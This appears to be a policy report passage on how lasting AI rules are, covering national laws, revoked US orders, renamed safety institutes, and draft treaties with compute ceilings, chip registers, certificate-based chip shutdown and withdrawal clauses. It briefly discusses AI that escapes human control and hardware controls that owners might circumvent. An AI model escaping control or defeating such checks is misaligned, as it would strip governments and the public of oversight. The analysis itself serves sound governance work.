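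The act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have also been delayed. They were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve the delay, which came after companies complained about cost and the technical standards ran late. Patashnik's work would lead one to expect such trouble, because few firms had yet spent much money on complying. The same law also tightened the act by banning AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

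In the United States, the states have acted first. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a rewrite that dropped the ban. Illinois has restricted particular uses, barring AI from providing therapy and employers from using AI that discriminates.

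None of these state laws carries out a promise to another country, and none limits how capable a system may be. Their reporting requirements would still help a government that had to show a treaty partner what its companies were doing. Congress could override all of these laws with a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws stay in force unless Congress or a court blocks them.

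China regulates AI services through ministry rules. Seven agencies issued its 2023 measures on generative AI, which require providers to control content. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. The measures don't apply to systems that developers don't offer to the Chinese public, so they don't limit research. Later rules require labels on AI-generated material and, since July 2026, cover services that imitate human companions.

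Several Chinese bodies share oversight of AI. The Cyberspace Administration polices content, the industry ministry promotes the sector, and the science ministry handles research ethics. None of them has authority over the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission. Ministries can change their rules quickly, so China could impose a limit on companies faster than the United States could, and could withdraw it just as quickly. Responsibility for Chinese export licensing was similarly divided at first, and enforcement was weak for years.

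### Orders revoked and institutes renamed

The first American attempt to oversee the most powerful AI systems ended with a change of president. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than a set amount of computation and to share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but had not finalized it. Thrower's work suggests that such an order is vulnerable to revocation.

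The US AI Safety Institute, which dated from the same period, outlived the order. It tested models in cooperation with their developers and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Part of the centre's evaluation work now serves the race with China. In his May testimony Michael cited one of its evaluations as evidence that the American lead had grown by a few months.

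Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work and added a team on criminal misuse. It kept the budget at about £66 million a year, several times the $10 million Congress set aside for the American institute in 2024. Neither institute was created by statute, so British ministers and the US commerce secretary could reorganize them without a legislative vote. Both still exist despite lacking that protection, and their staff give other governments technical contacts. A network linking them to institutes in other countries has also dropped "safety" from its name.

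An institute's new name shows what its government wants to be seen doing, but it is a poor measure of how much capacity the institute has lost. Judged by budget, the British institute looks much stronger than the American one.

No institution backs the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, although Trump described it as morally binding. Because it is between a government and companies, no other state would have grounds to complain if the signatories abandoned it. A company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might face legal action for deceiving investors or customers, which would incidentally enforce it.

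### Who can undo what

| Commitment or rule | Domestic anchor | Who can undo it | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear use, 2024 | A policy statement in a US defence act; nothing public in China | Either leader; Congress for the policy statement | Still stands, but Trump rescinded the presidential guidance behind it in June 2026 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | None | Either government | Launch reported in November; no public definition of an incident |
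| US–China understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | None of its own | Either leader, by denying it or reading it narrowly | Described by US officials; in no written statement |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The AI Act in the EU; national laws elsewhere | Any party, by giving notice | Gaining signatures; entry into force unconfirmed |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | None beyond existing laws of war | Any member can block a new rule | Two more years of work, legal status undecided |
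| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Directive 3000.09 in the United States | Any endorsing government | Lost its nuclear clause before it opened for endorsement |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Itself; Congress must hear of changes | The defence secretary or deputy | Trump ordered an update and yearly reviews in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Itself, a directly applicable law | The EU's Parliament and governments, on a Commission proposal | Enforcement on general-purpose models began in 2026; high-risk duties postponed |
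| California, New York and Illinois laws | State statutes | Each state; Congress; federal courts | In force or due in 2027; the president has sought to challenge state laws |
| Chinese rules on AI services | Ministry regulations | The issuing agencies or the party leadership | Extended several times |
| US executive order on AI, 2023 | Itself | The president | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US and UK AI institutes | No founding statute | The commerce secretary; British ministers | Renamed in 2025, with narrower mandates |
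| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Any company that signed, or the president | Too recent to judge |

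## Draft agreements and proposals on AI restraint

No government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI systems may become, so detailed proposals for one exist only in researchers' drafts. The drafts are precise about chips and computation but contain far less on the statutes, offices and military manuals that would keep a limit in force after the leaders who signed it left power.

### A treaty text with numbers in it

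The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until developers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They accept that governments are not ready to sign and offer the text as a model for negotiators.

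The draft would bar developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new model. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and anything smaller would need no approval. The ceiling is low enough that 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could do little further training on them.

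Inspectors can check such a rule only if they know where the chips are. Any set of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government had declared and inspectors could monitor. Governments would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because either would let a developer get the same result with less computation or fewer chips. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee all this, and either country could veto a decision by the technical staff.

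### What national law would have to supply

Scher and colleagues propose that each state create or empower an agency to enforce the agreement's ban on research. Its staff would keep in touch with researchers working near the forbidden subjects, penalize those who broke the ban, and run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Each state would also pass any statutes needed for the penalties. Fairly few people would need to be watched, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total.

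The other duties fall on the state as a whole. No article names an office to keep the chip register or receive inspectors, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for national authorities. The draft also has no article on how states should ratify it or what they should put into military doctrine.

In the United States, Congress would have to fill most of these gaps. American courts do not treat a treaty as creating crimes by itself, so prosecutors could not enforce the ceiling against a company without a statute. Scher and colleagues point to several precedents, including the chemical weapons act of 1998 and Congress's changes to the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. For the research ban they cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private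 citizen. No court has settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued a magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case.

The timetable is harder to defend. Governments would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find, register and bring together every covered set of chips. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took eighteen months to pass the implementing statute. Unless Congress acted in advance, the United States would probably be in breach by the fifth month. An appendix to the same paper more realistically allows two years for finding the smallest sets.

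Taiwan is a special case because its company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, but most states don't recognize its government. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan considers itself bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If it accepted AI limits in the same way, the obligation would rest almost entirely on its own law.

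Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might reach the full agreement in stages, though they call this path hypothetical, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to open in September 2026 would fit among the early steps.

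The paper also lists five steps Washington could take at home now, such as setting up a government team to assess models. A president could order all five without Congress, so they could start quickly. But agencies without a founding statute are more likely to close, as Lewis found.

### Starting from national regulation

Belfield's plan, written in September 2024 and released in July 2025, takes the opposite order, beginning with national rules and adding international institutions later. A company would have to notify its government before a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. Over time the government would also require a risk assessment and possibly advance approval, with audits of data centres and independent tests before release.

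An International AI Agency would then align national rules and check that governments applied them. Belfield models it on the IAEA, which took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model text for inspections. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most powerful models themselves.

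This sequence fits the history of the American weapons bans, in which the domestic decision usually came first. It also means that such a plan has the weaknesses of the national rules it starts from. For the United States, Belfield started from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked before the paper came out.

The chip agreement has more force. A company that stops buying new chips soon falls behind, so a state cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. But the agreement depends on exporters continuing to refuse sales, and the Trump administration has already licensed sales to China of a chip that earlier rules had blocked. Belfield also expects China would probably stay outside the agency, at least at first. His plan would then restrain allies and customers more than the main rival.

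### Rules built into chips

Engineers could also build a limit into the equipment. In one version Belfield describes, a small extra processor would let a chip run normally only while it kept receiving signed certificates from an outside authority. Without them, the chip would slow down or stop. Another option is to restrict how fast chips exchange data, so that a buyer could run existing models on them but not link thousands together to train a new one.

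Scher and colleagues consider giving the United States and China each a switch that could permanently disable the other's large clusters, or requiring new chips to get regular approval from several states to keep working. The draft lists remote shutdown only as a possible method of monitoring, but the commentary presents these stronger devices as options for governments that worry about withdrawal, because the remaining states could shut down the chips of a state that left.

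A statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it, but officials can weaken it by letting the office that applies it run down. If chips needed certificates to work, they would stop working when the issuing office ran down, so a government could not restart forbidden training by cutting that office's budget. Finland's destruction of its mines delays a reversal in a similar way, because the mines would have to be replaced.

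The proposals don't settle details that determine how much time the devices would gain. By MIRI's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in under three hours. If certificates lasted a month, a state that broke with the others could complete many forbidden runs before its chips stopped. Short-lived certificates would leave less time for such runs, but every failure in the issuing system would then interrupt legal work.

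The devices are also not ready. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that reliable versions would take two to five years to develop, and they think current chips have security flaws that their owners could exploit. AI chips last only a few years, so manufacturers would have to build the device into each new generation, and a state with its own chip factories could leave it out. The largest obstacle may be getting states to agree, since few defence ministries would accept computers that a rival could switch off, and a stolen key could do as much damage as an attack.

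### How a fixed limit drifts

A limit on computation is easy to write into a statute, but it becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. If a legislature enacted the 10²⁴ ceiling and never amended it, then after five years at that rate a legal run could produce a model that would have taken 243 (3⁵) times as much computation when the law was enacted, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about twelve times the computation that Belfield gives for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023.

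To keep blocking what the statute originally blocked, legislators would have to lower the ceiling to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level at which the draft requires any permission. Sixteen H100s, which their owner would not have to declare, could do that much training in about three days. When the statute passed, the equivalent run would have taken the same chips two years.

The research ban is meant to slow this decline. If it cut the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, the total decline over five years would be about 7.6-fold, which officials could probably manage with occasional changes. But threefold is an average over past years, and some advances come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of progress.

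The obvious remedy is to let officials update the number. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a ceiling at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Scher and colleagues present the council's consensus rule as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement. But the rule also lets either government loosen the limit by blocking updates, because a ceiling that nobody lowers becomes weaker every year.

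National law adds another difficulty. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as enforceable law, partly because doing so would have raised doubts about handing lawmaking to an international body. Congress would therefore probably have to authorize an agency to put each new ceiling into a regulation. An administration that disliked the agreement could then delay the regulation or weaken it.

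Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency lower the ceiling on its own but requiring a congressional vote to raise it. It could also write into the statute that the ceiling falls threefold each year unless somebody acts. Both measures would make the rule more durable but mistakes harder to correct. If the research ban worked and progress nearly stopped, an automatic reduction would soon forbid training that posed no danger. Officials may also want to raise the ceiling for other reasons. Belfield expects his proposed threshold to rise over time because he wants it to cover only the few largest systems.

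### Ending or leaving the agreement

A limit can also outlive its purpose if researchers find safe ways to build more powerful systems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how governments would decide that this had happened. He calls any condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and any condition for permanently ending the agreement a termination condition.

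Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has fallen, even though companies will work hard to satisfy it. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its assessment still has a way out. It is verifiable if every member can tell whether it has been met, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used it successfully. Finke ranks the criteria in that order, assuming the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

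No condition for ending the limit does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify and common in treaties, but it is unrelated to the level of danger, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Proven progress in safety would be the most accurate condition, but researchers don't agree on what would count as proof. A long period without accidents is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence about more powerful systems not yet built, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

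Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and none specified when its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty could end. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state leaving early, with notice periods ranging from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty.

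He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out conditions for relaxing its restrictions. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. The proposal combines an expert body with a sunset clause, a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it.

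Both parts make the agreement less durable. An agreement that must be renewed every five years needs four renewals to last beyond its twentieth year. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all four succeed is about 66 percent. A sunset also removes the protection that veto players give to an existing rule, because a government can end the agreement by refusing to renew it. But members have to reconsider any outdated number at least every five years, and a government that is unsure about AI may sign for five years when it would not sign permanently.

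The expert body reduces durability less, but only if governments don't interfere with it. They might disagree with its experts about which dangers matter. Finke also expects them to see a binding verdict as a loss of sovereignty, so he leaves the final decision with the states. Funding is another weak point. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council's members pay for the technical body, so at first either the United States or China could cripple it by withholding its share.

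Finke would also let a single state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to match the members and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, so members who gave notice when building began could resume training by the time it opened. Most treaties require more notice, with four months at the 28th percentile of notice periods for the 86 agreements in a study he cites. In choosing four months, he assumes that the members cannot predict or prevent an outsider's progress. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

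The MIRI draft requires a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for such strong conditions. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips, so the clause would probably matter most as a justification for the other members' response.

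Neither proposal considers how these timetables would work with a national statute. If a president gave notice and the treaty lapsed for the United States four months later, a criminal ban on large training runs would still bind American companies until Congress repealed it. In the emergency that Finke describes, that delay could defeat the purpose of the short notice period. Congress could avoid this by having the statute end with the treaty, as it did for the free-trade agreement with South Korea, but then the president could end both. A waiver for a defined emergency, with a vote in Congress, would be a compromise. When Congress made the nuclear exception for India, it kept the rule in place for all other countries.

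### How reversible the rules should be

The first argument against strong entrenchment is the harm a ban would do. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They reply that people could keep using existing models and that the technical body could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Their main argument is that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10 percent, which would justify far greater sacrifices. Their case therefore depends heavily on that estimate, which no experiment can check. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has little reason to accept a ban lasting decades.

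Governments might also entrench the wrong rule. Scher and colleagues call their own numbers best guesses, and the American exception for tear gas shows that a disputed compromise can last for decades once enough people can block a change. The reply is that keeping an unnecessary limit too long does less harm than lifting a necessary one, because governments would lose some years of benefits in the first case but could not undo the release of an uncontrollable system in the second. This is a good reason to make loosening slower than tightening, but a weaker reason to make loosening nearly impossible, because officials and voters may stop defending a rule they come to see as pointless.

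A further objection is that the MIRI draft would expand state power. Governments would know where every large set of chips was, follow the employment of some researchers and let foreign officials interview them. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people could control a superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom. That may be true, but the powers created by the agreement would still need limits. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as narrow mandates and transparency. National statutes could turn these into enforceable rights, as the chemical weapons act did by letting companies insist on a warrant.

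The last objection is that a state bound by its own laws could not respond if an outsider raced ahead. Finke points to the withdrawal clause and adds that a state with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. Scher and colleagues propose export controls and sanctions against outsiders and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres. This would require members to remain willing to use force through many changes of government, which no statute can guarantee.

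### Which anchor suits which limit

| Restraint | Best-suited anchor | Main weakness | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Criminal statute, with an agency setting the number | Drift, and little hold over the state's own laboratories | Foreign inspectors; a vote needed to raise the limit |
| Chip tracking | Registration and licensing routine | Officials can relax it case by case | Published figures; devices in the chips |
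| Human control of weapons | Doctrine, training and reviews of new weapons | The defence ministry can rewrite it, sometimes in secret | A statute requiring notice and records |

A criminal statute suits training limits because most large training runs take place in companies, which have lawyers, shareholders and a reason to fear prosecution. Like the chemical weapons laws, it would do much less to restrain a state's own military laboratories. There the agreement would depend on foreign inspectors, who would have less access to the most sensitive facilities under the MIRI draft.

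Chip tracking is closest to work that officials already do. Belfield thinks a register could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. However, export licensing covers goods that leave the country, so an American register of chips that stay in the country would probably need its own statute. Registration costs a company far less than a lost sale, so by Patashnik's reasoning, firms should resist it less than they resist export bans, particularly once they have built the software to do it.

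Neither proposal would do much to keep people in control of weapons. A drone needs far less computing power than 16 H100s, and the MIRI draft lets armed forces keep running existing models. A limit on how officers use those models has to be in their orders and courses, backed by a law requiring that Congress be notified when the orders change. The armed forces are already writing those orders, well ahead of the talks in Geneva.
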